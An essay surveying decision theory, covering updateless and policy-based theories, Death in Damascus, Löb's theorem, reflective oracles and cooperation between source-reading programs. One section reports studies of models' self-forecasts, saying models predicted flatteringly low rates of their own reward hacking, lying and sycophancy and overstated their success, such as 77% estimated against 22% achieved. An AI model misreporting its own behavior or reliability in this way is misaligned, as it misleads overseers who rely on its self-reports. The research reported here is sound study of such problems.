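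Theorists disagree about how early the prior should be. Barnett's philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, describes a related theory by the philosopher Christopher Meacham that uses "ur-priors", the credences an agent should have if it had no evidence. Barnett objects that ur-priors would leave out the relevant information even if there were a non-arbitrary way to specify them, and that the agent needs to reason from a point before the prediction, but not from total ignorance.

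A comment under Dai's 2009 post suggests choosing from the developer's point of view. The agent would give the answers its developer would have put in a giant table, given enough time and computing power. This is a natural choice for a developer, whose beliefs at the agent's release are much better informed than any ur-prior. But the agent would miss bargains that depend on facts the developer already knew. If the Predictor tossed its coin last year and the developer saw it land tails, the developer would enter "refuse" in the table.

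### Being updateless about mathematics

The Predictor could also use a mathematical fact that the agent doesn't yet know, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd. If it is odd, the Predictor asks for $100. If it is even, the Predictor pays $10,000 to agents who would have paid if it had been odd. Before calculating the digit, an agent might give each possibility a probability of one half and favor paying. An updating agent refuses to pay once it calculates that the digit is odd.

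To follow the earlier policy, the agent must still give weight to a world in which the digit is even, although it can prove that the digit is odd. Likewise, if the digit is even, the Predictor must work out what the agent would do after proving that the digit is odd. The agent and the Predictor therefore both need logical counterfactuals, as FDT does.

An agent with limited computing power can't choose its policy before doing any mathematics, because comparing policies requires mathematics. It may choose badly if it decides too quickly, but if it thinks for longer, it may learn the digit and lose its reason to pay. It also can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. It can't just avoid calculating the digit either, since the digit might be useful for another task.

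An agent could compromise by updating on some mathematical facts but not others, but nobody has a general rule for choosing which. Dai (2023) writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that it isn't clear how to make even the most obvious version of the idea work. A researcher replying to him describes an attempt that uses logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they calculate.

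### Do acts and policies have separate theories?

Some philosophers think that UDT doesn't conflict with CDT or EDT, because CDT and EDT evaluate acts, given what the agent now believes, while UDT evaluates policies. Someone can consistently say that paying the mugger is part of the best policy but is still a bad act. MacAskill takes a similar view in his critique of FDT.

One reply distinguishes advising an agent from designing one. An adviser treats a decision problem as a set of beliefs and a list of options, while a designer treats it as an environment in which one can install a decision procedure and calculate what happens. The environment may use the procedure's output more than once, including its output for observations the agent never makes. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent receives on heads depends on what the procedure does on tails. A description that begins after tails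 leaves out the heads case, so the designer can't use it to calculate how well the procedure does.

The design view also lets us set aside problems in which an agent's beliefs don't match what would happen if it were actually in the problem. The smoking lesion problem fails this test for CDT, much as it did for EDT, because if everyone smokes, there are no non-smokers to compare them with. Counterfactual mugging passes this test because a payer and a refuser can both face it with accurate beliefs, and payers do better on average.

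A further argument against separate theories is that an agent's choices serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. An agent that refuses to pay on tails saves $100 but makes itself $10,000 poorer on heads. Advice that is best for each choice taken separately therefore works against the agent as a whole.

Someone who evaluates acts can reply that the agent has learned the coin landed tails and has no reason to keep pursuing a goal that also covered heads. This argument also puts UDT at a disadvantage, because UDT needs a prior that the description of the situation doesn't supply, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs (including, for CDT, beliefs about causes). But even if the theories answer different questions, the agent facing the mugger can't both pay and refuse, and distinguishing acts from policies doesn't settle which it should do.

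### Policy-based causal decision theory

Barnett's own theory, policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT), keeps the focus on policies and avoids logical counterfactuals. It adds a node for the agent's policy to the causal graph. In Newcomb's problem, this node has arrows to the act and the prediction, like the decision rule in the earlier graph, and a PCDT agent sets it and follows the effects forward:

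EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π_a)) · U(o)

Here o runs over the outcomes, Cr is the agent's credence, and π_a means being the kind of agent that does a in this problem. PCDT recommends one-boxing because the policy causes both the act and the prediction. It recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem because the policy has no effect on the lesion. The smoking result separates PCDT from the version of UDT in Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, because that version weighs consequences the way EDT does. Barnett argues that an evidential theory of policies would still tell people not to smoke.

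A gym membership shows how PCDT treats an agent's own past mistakes. Membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, who gets a $100 discount if she preregistered last year. She can't remember whether she did, and gives it probability p. The best plan would have been to preregister and then join, so a crude policy theory would tell her to join whatever p is. PCDT varies only the present decision and leaves her uncertainty about last year alone:

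p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

She should therefore join only if p is at least one half, as CDT also says.

Causal decision theorists will question the new policy node. A policy can affect a prediction made last Friday only if it was in place by then, and Barnett accepts that choosing to one-box means choosing to have been a one-boxer all along. For software, the node does correspond to something physical, such as the weights a developer fixed before the Predictor examined them. The developer can set those weights, but it is much less clear that the agent can set them when it later chooses. The arrows from one policy to the actions of two copies also need justifying, because altering the program on one machine leaves its twin unchanged.

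PCDT also requires a choice of prior. In the gym case it uses the agent's current credences, but in other cases it has the agent ignore certain observations. Barnett concedes that this is counterintuitive but argues that a theory needs it to give proper weight to Predictors and simulations. Ignoring them also lets an agent give assurances that others can rely on.

### Dai's later doubts

By 2023, Dai was "really not sure" that UDT was on the right track. UDT had first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, including Newcomb's problem, cooperation between twins and counterfactual mugging. He now thought its main lesson might be that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realized, and he listed seven open problems.

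One problem with UDT is that its utility function ranks complete histories of the world, so it can't represent the wish that *this* copy, rather than another, should get the money. Humans seem to have such wishes. Another problem is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and treat its correlation with other agents as a mathematical question, which humans can't do.

Dai also describes a population in which UDT agents do worse than their rivals. Most members follow UDT and a few follow CDT, nobody can tell which is which, and random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are the small ones used earlier and 90% of the population follows UDT. If the UDT agents all cooperate, each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If they all defected, they would get nothing, so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect and expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a CDT agent in this population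 has no reason to want to become a UDT agent.

A commenter replies that this is a familiar kind of advantage, because an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe that their choices are linked to its own. That explains the result, but it also means that UDT agents' success depends on who else is in the population and whether they can recognize one another. Another commenter, who is developing a separate mathematical theory of agents, argues that progress on that theory supports the intuition behind UDT even if none of UDT's early formal versions is right. Dai was not persuaded and still regarded most of the seven problems as "wide open".

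## When an agent predicts its own choice

So far, the agent's beliefs have mostly stayed fixed while it compared its options. But an agent that others can predict may learn something from how its deliberation is going, and this can change which option looks best.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper gave the best-known example in 1978. In the version that Levinstein and Soares use in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a man in Damascus meets Death, who says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay where he is or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday Death predicted which city the man would choose, and he must go there whatever happens now. His predictions are always right. The man values his life at $1,000, so the payoffs are these:

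| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Man stays | $0 | $1,000 |
| Man flees | $999 | −$1 |

If the man is sure he will stay, he must also be sure that Death will be in Damascus. CDT then values staying at $0 and fleeing at $999. If he is sure he will flee, CDT values fleeing at −$1 and staying at $1,000. As soon as he settles on one city, CDT recommends the other. EDT recommends staying whichever city he settles on, because he dies either way and staying saves the dollar.

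Richard Jeffrey, whose formula EDT uses, proposed a test for choices of this kind. A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best to an agent who is sure of making it. Skyrms (1990) writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest evidential value isn't always the right one.

Suppose the Predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate. An agent that is sure it will take one box expects $990,000, but it would expect $991,000 from taking both, so one-boxing fails the test. Two-boxing passes, because an agent that is sure it will take both boxes expects $11,000 and would expect only $10,000 from taking one. In Death in Damascus, neither city passes the test.

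### Deliberation that settles

Skyrms also developed a theory of deliberation in which an agent treats its current leaning as evidence. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce use it to handle cases like this one. Let p be the man's probability that he will stay, which is also his probability that Death will be in Damascus. CDT gives:

U(stay) = 1,000(1 − p)

U(flee) = 1,000p − 1

If he starts at p = 0.9, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But it is too early to flee, because he knows that he tends to do what CDT favors. The high value of fleeing should make him think he is more likely to flee, and therefore that Death is more likely to be in Aleppo. He lowers p and recalculates until the two options are equally good, at p = 0.5005, when each is worth $499.50.

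Whether he gets there depends on how strongly he reacts. Suppose he changes p by 0.0001 for every dollar of difference between the options. Then p goes from 0.9 to 0.820 to 0.756, covering a fifth of the remaining distance each time. If he changes it by 0.001 per dollar, p jumps back and forth between 0.9 and 0.101 forever. A program that deliberated like this would need a time limit, and its choice could depend on when the time ran out.

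The man's beliefs don't determine his choice even after they settle. Joyce thinks he is then permitted to go to either city, while Arntzenius thinks CDT tells him only what to believe. Levinstein and Soares dislike both answers. On Joyce's view, the man is permitted to pay $1 to flee to Aleppo even though he knows he will die there. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019), Armendt applies the same dynamics and concludes that instability is not a difficulty for CDT.

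In one of Schwarz's cases, Death predicts the man's choice of city correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure what to do. He has a 40% chance of surviving if he picks a city and sticks to it. But neither city is ratifiable, so if only ratifiable choices are rational, none of his choices is rational. Schwarz isn't sure what to say about such cases.

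A bookmaker like Demski's can also exploit an agent whose beliefs have settled. In LessWrong's *Death in Damascus*, the man chooses a city and can buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. With p near one half, CDT values the ticket at about $5.50, so he buys it. Once he has chosen a city, he expects to die and sells the ticket back for a cent.

In a variant by Arif Ahmed, fleeing is free, and a stranger offers to sell the man a coin for $1. Death can foresee whether he will buy the coin, but not how it will land. If he tosses the coin to pick his city, he has an even chance of surviving, which is worth $499 after he pays for the coin. If he picks without it, he is certain to die. But whatever p is, at least one city is worth $500 or more according to CDT, so CDT recommends not buying the coin.

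Schwarz answers in *Dicing with death* that someone who follows CDT can't settle on either city. Deliberation leaves him exactly undecided between them and certain that he won't toss the coin, so something other than deliberation has to break the tie. This fairly describes the man's state of mind, but in Ahmed's story Death can predict the tie-breaker too, so the man still dies.

### Setting the output instead of the act

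An FDT agent doesn't waver between staying in Damascus and fleeing, because it supposes that Death's prediction changes with the output of its decision function. If the man flees, Death will be in Aleppo and he will die $1 poorer than if he had stayed. FDT recommends staying, even when he is already sure he will stay. It also recommends buying Ahmed's coin, which is worth $499 when the alternative is certain death. EDT makes the same recommendations.

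Levinstein and Soares then add an option that CDT rejects no matter how long the agent deliberates. Travel to Aleppo is free, and the man can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If he dies there, he gets to talk with the gods, which he values at $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
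| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities dominate Olympus, so a CDT agent goes to one of them, where Death meets it and it gets nothing. EDT and FDT agents climb Olympus and get $500. Levinstein and Soares think this case refutes every standard version of CDT. A convinced two-boxer will probably disagree, since it is another case in which predictable agents profit from choosing a dominated option.

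The same paper discusses a case that is awkward for FDT. An agent with a gun must decide whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more inclined to shoot and also makes them miss. A CDT agent's deliberation settles when it assigns probability 0.25 to having the lesion, because the expected value of shooting is then −30 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75 = 0, the same as not shooting. If nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion and nearly everyone who doesn't shoot lacks it, the agent shoots about a quarter of the time and gets about −7.5 on average. Armendt denies that the case is a counterexample to CDT.

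Levinstein and Soares say that a lesion can't change the output of a fixed function, so the story must explain how the lesion affects the act in some other way. In their version, some people shoot or hold back automatically, whatever FDT recommends. Among the rest, the lesion is as common as in the whole population, so the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it. They admit that agents who shoot may do worse on average than those who don't, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Causal decision theorists explain why two-boxers find an empty box in much the same way.

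### Can an agent have a probability for its own choice?

All this assumes that the man can have a probability for his choice while he is still making it. Isaac Levi denied this, arguing that "deliberation crowds out prediction". On his view, a person deliberating about an option treats it as still open, and he no longer does so once he is forecasting what he will do. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn likewise argued that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between.

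One argument for their view concerns betting. We often measure how strongly someone believes something by the bets he would accept. But a bet that pays the man $10 if he stays in Damascus gives him a new reason to stay, so the odds he accepts may show what he is willing to do rather than what he expects to do.

Joyce and the philosopher Alan Hájek think that agents can have probabilities for their own choices. A defender of this view can reply that the betting argument shows only that bets are a poor way to measure those probabilities. Similarly, a footballer can affect the result of her own match, so her bets on it are a poor guide to her opinion of how it will go, but she still has an opinion.

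CDT's own formula gives a further argument that an agent needs probabilities for its own acts. As Joyce (2009) writes it in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, the formula contains probabilities for dependency hypotheses but not for acts. But when there is a Predictor, the two are connected. Death will be in Damascus if and only if the man stays there, so if he has no probability for staying, he can't have one for Death's location, and he can't apply the formula.

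Levi's view is more plausible when nobody is predicting the agent. Professor Procrastinate, a character in philosophers' examples, always puts things off, so he predicts that he won't write a review he has good reason to write. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, approaches his case through what she calls the happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Someone who expects to write the review because it is worth writing doesn't need that prediction to decide. But Procrastinate's prediction gives him information that his reasons for writing don't.

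A program can assign a probability to its own next act. But if that probability is zero or one, EDT can't evaluate the acts that the program is sure it won't choose.

### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

An agent that can read its own code may be able to prove what it will do. *Embedded Agency* shows how this can go wrong. An agent A can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The universe is a program U that pays whatever amount the agent takes. The agent has the code of both programs and spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences like this:

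"If A takes 5, U pays x, and if A takes 10, U pays y."

An agent choosing between $5 and $10 searches for a proof that it gets x dollars if it takes the $5 and y dollars if it takes the $10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though we would expect it to find no such proof.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true". Löb showed that the system can then prove P itself. With □P standing for "P has a proof", this is

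□(□P → P) → □P

In the agent's case, let P be "if A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. U then pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because A doesn't take 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this too, because it knows both programs.
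4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The proof is valid. "If A takes 10, U pays 0" is true only because A doesn't take 10, and A doesn't take 10 because it found the proof. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof and notes that the agent can't avoid it by thinking for longer. The example is slightly contrived, because the agent takes $5 when it finds a proof and $10 when it doesn't. If it acted on any proof about its options, its choice would depend on the order in which it searched for proofs.

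*Issue with the 5 10 problem* questions this use of Löb's theorem because a proof of P makes P true only if the agent acts on the proof. That is correct, but the agent's code makes it act on such proofs.

Language models don't choose by searching for proofs, but they can make the same underlying mistake. A purchasing agent that wrongly believes a supplier never delivers will never order from that supplier, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

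Löb's theorem also affects theories of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics become inconsistent when they describe agents that can reason about their own beliefs, and it proposes weaker replacements. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem that can help agents with limited computing power cooperate.

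### Remedies and their costs

Under the *chicken rule*, an agent that proves it will take the $5 takes the $10 instead. If its proofs are reliable, it can never prove in advance that it will avoid an option, so every option remains possible as far as it can tell. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a hack because it avoids one contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals. The rule also fails if there is a Predictor. Suppose the agent can prove that a perfectly accurate Predictor expects it to take the $5. If the agent supposes that it takes the $10, it must conclude that the Predictor expects it to take the $10 as well as expecting it to take the $5.

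Another remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent sometimes picks an option at random to learn what each one leads to. If it takes the $5 in 1% of its choices, it loses an average of five cents per choice. Exploration does far more harm when one of the options is deleting a customer's database.

Exploration can also mislead an agent about a Predictor. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box, except in a random 1% of games, when it explores by taking both. The Predictor knows this but can't foresee the random draws, so it always fills the closed box. The agent gets $1,001,000 when it explores and $1,000,000 when it doesn't, and concludes that two-boxing is better. If it switches to two-boxing, the Predictor stops filling the box. The agent then gets nothing in the few random games in which it takes one box, so it never switches back. It has measured the effect of departing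 from its policy in a single game, which differs from the effect of changing the policy.

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* takes a third approach, in which the agent reasons about altered copies of itself. For each option, the agent imagines a copy whose code makes it take that option in this decision, then chooses the option whose copy provably does best. The copy that takes $10 gets $10, so the agent takes it. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* says that a similar remedy works by restoring a barrier between the decision process and the rest of the world. If the world contains a Predictor's model of the agent, someone must still decide whether to alter that model too, and FDT and CDT differ on this choice.

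### Consistent beliefs about oneself

An agent can avoid some of these contradictions if its beliefs about itself remain uncertain. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, will output 1 with a probability above a threshold p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the two are equal (Kusum, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*).

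A program could ask an oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the threshold at which the oracle may answer randomly.

The man in Damascus could use the oracle in the same way. He asks whether he will stay with probability above 0.5005, then flees if the answer is yes and stays if it is no. If the oracle answers yes 49.95% of the time, he stays with probability exactly 0.5005, and his belief about himself is correct. But the oracle gives a fresh random answer to every question, so if Death consulted the same oracle, he would learn only the odds and could no longer be a perfect Predictor.

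Mathematicians have proved that reflective oracles exist. Some are *limit computable*, meaning that a program can compute approximations that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities, though it may not be able to compute how close each approximation is.

Kusum applies reflective oracles to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that combines many hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. No program can calculate the method's forecasts, which makes it hard for the method to model a world containing other predictors like itself. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is one of the hypotheses it considers, and it predicts nearly as well as any of them. For example, if a hypothesis has a 100-bit description, the predictor's total loss is at most 100 bits more than that hypothesis's loss, however long the data go on.

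Such a predictor can also learn part of a pattern. In Kusum's example, every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before it, while the other bits may follow no computable rule. Similarly, an agent could learn that a Predictor's forecasts, revealed after each choice, match its choices, even without a complete theory of how it chooses.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to describe ideal agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. A universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, so these agents start out expecting others to resemble them. They therefore treat their own choices as evidence about what others will do, as EDT recommends, and cooperate with an exact twin.

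Meulemans and colleagues also prove that when several such agents interact, they approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent in it. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. This is a modest standard, because an agent could apparently remain in such an equilibrium while being wrong about options it never tries, like the purchasing agent with the reliable supplier. These agents would also inherit EDT's weakness to XOR blackmail.

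Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no oracle, but it is far too slow for practical use. It works like a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

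Some of these statements can be about the prices themselves, such as a statement that is true if its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price stayed well below 50 cents, traders could profit by buying, and if it stayed well above, they could profit by selling. The price therefore approaches 50 cents, much as the man's probability of staying approaches 0.5005.

An agent that takes its beliefs from such a market can still fail the five-and-ten problem, as *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains. A trader can bet that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent believes the resulting price and takes the $5. Because the agent didn't take the $10, the trader loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round. Forced exploration makes the trader lose money on this bet in some rounds, but it has the drawbacks described above.

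### How well language models forecast themselves

People can ask a language model what it would do, even though it has no oracle or market to consult. In an experiment described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations. It predicted its behavior more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior, which suggests that it had information about itself that the records lacked.

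Later work gives less impressive explanations for results like this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts and does not treat it as evidence that they are aware of how they process information. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested whether a model's answers about language match the probabilities it assigns to sentences. The answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined, a simple statistical tool given only an encoding of the input did as well as the models themselves.

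Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much larger test with 12 models and nine evaluations of behavior, including reward hacking and lying under pressure. To measure sycophancy, for example, they recorded how often, in each subject, a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions followed the actual rates perfectly, and 0 that they didn't follow them at all.

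| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, with its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
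| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to matter, so asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. It mainly made the answers more flattering. When the models predicted harmful behavior from a description, they gave rates for themselves that averaged 15 percentage points lower than their rates for a generic agent.

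Frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 weren't significantly more accurate than smaller ones at reporting on themselves, although the data can't rule out a small improvement. The study concerns rates across many situations, so a model might still be able to predict a particular answer. But a model's statement that it would take one box is weak evidence that it will.

Models are also poor at predicting whether they will succeed at a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that all the models they tested were overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent estimated a 77% success rate after finishing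 its tasks, but the actual rate was 22%.

Training can help an agent predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. The agent became better at recognizing early which tasks it would fail, but there was little sign that it could tell which attempts at the same task would fail. Someone who had watched it try each task many times could have made similar forecasts.

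### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models learned to predict the kind of behavior in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behavior before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. To solve it, training would have to produce a model whose predictions match how it behaves after that training.

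Public forecasts about people can have the same problem. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after it is announced and people react to it. The continuity condition matters because the man in Damascus might flee if told he was certain to stay, and stay if told he was certain to flee.

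The opposite problem is that several forecasts may come true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. If the system announces 10%, the chance of success becomes 10%, and announcing 90% would make it 90%. An announcement of 80% would also come true, but only precariously. Accuracy can't determine which of these answers the system should give, so a system that is only supposed to answer questions influences the company's future by choosing one.

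One proposal is to ask how likely the startup would be to succeed if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that the founder does read it, so this would describe the wrong world. He suggests that the system report a set of probabilities C that satisfies

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here f(C′) is the chance of success if people act on the narrower set C′. C contains exactly the chances of success that can result when people narrow C down. There is always a smallest set with this property, and the system reports it, so it has no choice to make.

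For simple questions, Heitzig restricts the answers to intervals. Under a mild assumption, one end of the interval is the probability that would hold if the system gave no information, and the other is the self-fulfilling value reached by repeatedly asking for a single number. Suppose the founder's chance of success would be 30% with no information, and repeated forecasts would fall from there to 10%. The system then reports 10% to 30%. This leaves out 90%, which would also have been self-fulfilling if announced. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, but here its interval would have to cover at least 10% to 90%, which gives the founder very little information.

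An agent that forecasts its own work is both the founder and the system. If a coding agent expects to fail, it may give up early and fail. If it expects to succeed, it may keep trying and finish the task, so either forecast would be accurate. Heitzig wants to stop a question-answering system from choosing between such forecasts, but an agent that wants to finish the task has a good reason to choose the forecast of success.

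## Cooperation between programs that can read each other

A CDT agent defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because its choice can't affect the other player's. But if the players are programs that read each other's code before they act, whoever writes one program causally influences what the other does. So even a developer who follows CDT can have a reason to submit a program that cooperates.

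### Program equilibrium

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the standard formal version of this idea in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the source code of the other player's program and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could raise their expected payoff by switching programs while the other player's program stays the same.

The simplest cooperative example is a program called CliqueBot:

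```
def clique_bot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == my_code:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

In the small prisoner's dilemma used earlier (where a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −1), two CliqueBots cooperate and get 1 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, with 0 each. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits two earlier writers, Howard and McAfee, with the same program as CliqueBot.

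CliqueBot's cooperation is fragile because it depends on the exact text of the code. As Critch points out, adding a comment to one copy makes the two copies defect against each other. A developer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to check each one in advance.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this guarantee assumes that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about what the programs do.

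When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this rule, but Löb's theorem guarantees cooperation. The same theorem led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The second FairBot's code ensures that if A has a proof, B is true. The first one's code ensures that if B has a proof, A is true.
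2. Suppose "A and B" has a proof. Then A has a proof, and so does B.
3. By step 1, both A and B are then true.
4. So if "A and B" has a proof, it is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this too, because the argument uses only the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The argument works even if the two programs have different text, so different programmers can write them in different languages. The pair is also a program equilibrium. A player who switches to another program gets at most 1 if that program cooperates with FairBot, and at most 0 otherwise, because FairBot then defects.

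The result depends on what each program tries to prove. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) compares FairBot with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CUPODs defect against each other, because the Löb argument produces a proof of mutual defection. Many readers expect CUPOD to cooperate more easily than FairBot because it seems nicer.

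In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed that when FairBot meets CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, if both search only up to a fixed proof length. FairBot looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that FairBot defects. In the paper's formal system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two searches succeed or fail together. The programs therefore make opposite choices, and FairBot must be the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it.

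### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. It gets 1 from this game and could have had 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

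CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets the condition, but proving this requires the stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one, and it can't prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent). Once the second condition holds, the first leads to the same circular dependence as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again shows that both programs cooperate.

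Each cell below shows the row program's action, then the column program's, with the row program's payoff in brackets. C means cooperate and D means defect.

| | DefectBot | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | D, D (0) | D, C (2) | D, D (0) | D, D (0) |
| CooperateBot | C, D (−1) | C, C (1) | C, C (1) | C, D (−1) |
| FairBot | D, D (0) | C, C (1) | C, C (1) | C, C (1) |
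| PrudentBot | D, D (0) | D, C (2) | C, C (1) | C, C (1) |

If each program plays all four, including a copy of itself, PrudentBot scores 4, FairBot 3, DefectBot 2 and CooperateBot 0. PrudentBot couldn't score this high without checking how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this type that considers only how its opponent treats it can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, since both opponents would provably cooperate with it.

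Exploiting CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, may seem unfair. Barasz and colleagues reply, half-jokingly, that a person with a cold is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that "cooperates" by not making her sicker, and she owes it nothing in return. This reply is less convincing when CooperateBot is spending somebody's money, because exploiting it then harms that person.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Another opponent, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot.

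### Simulating the opponent

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the result. But if two such programs meet, each keeps simulating the other and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's response to it and copies that response.

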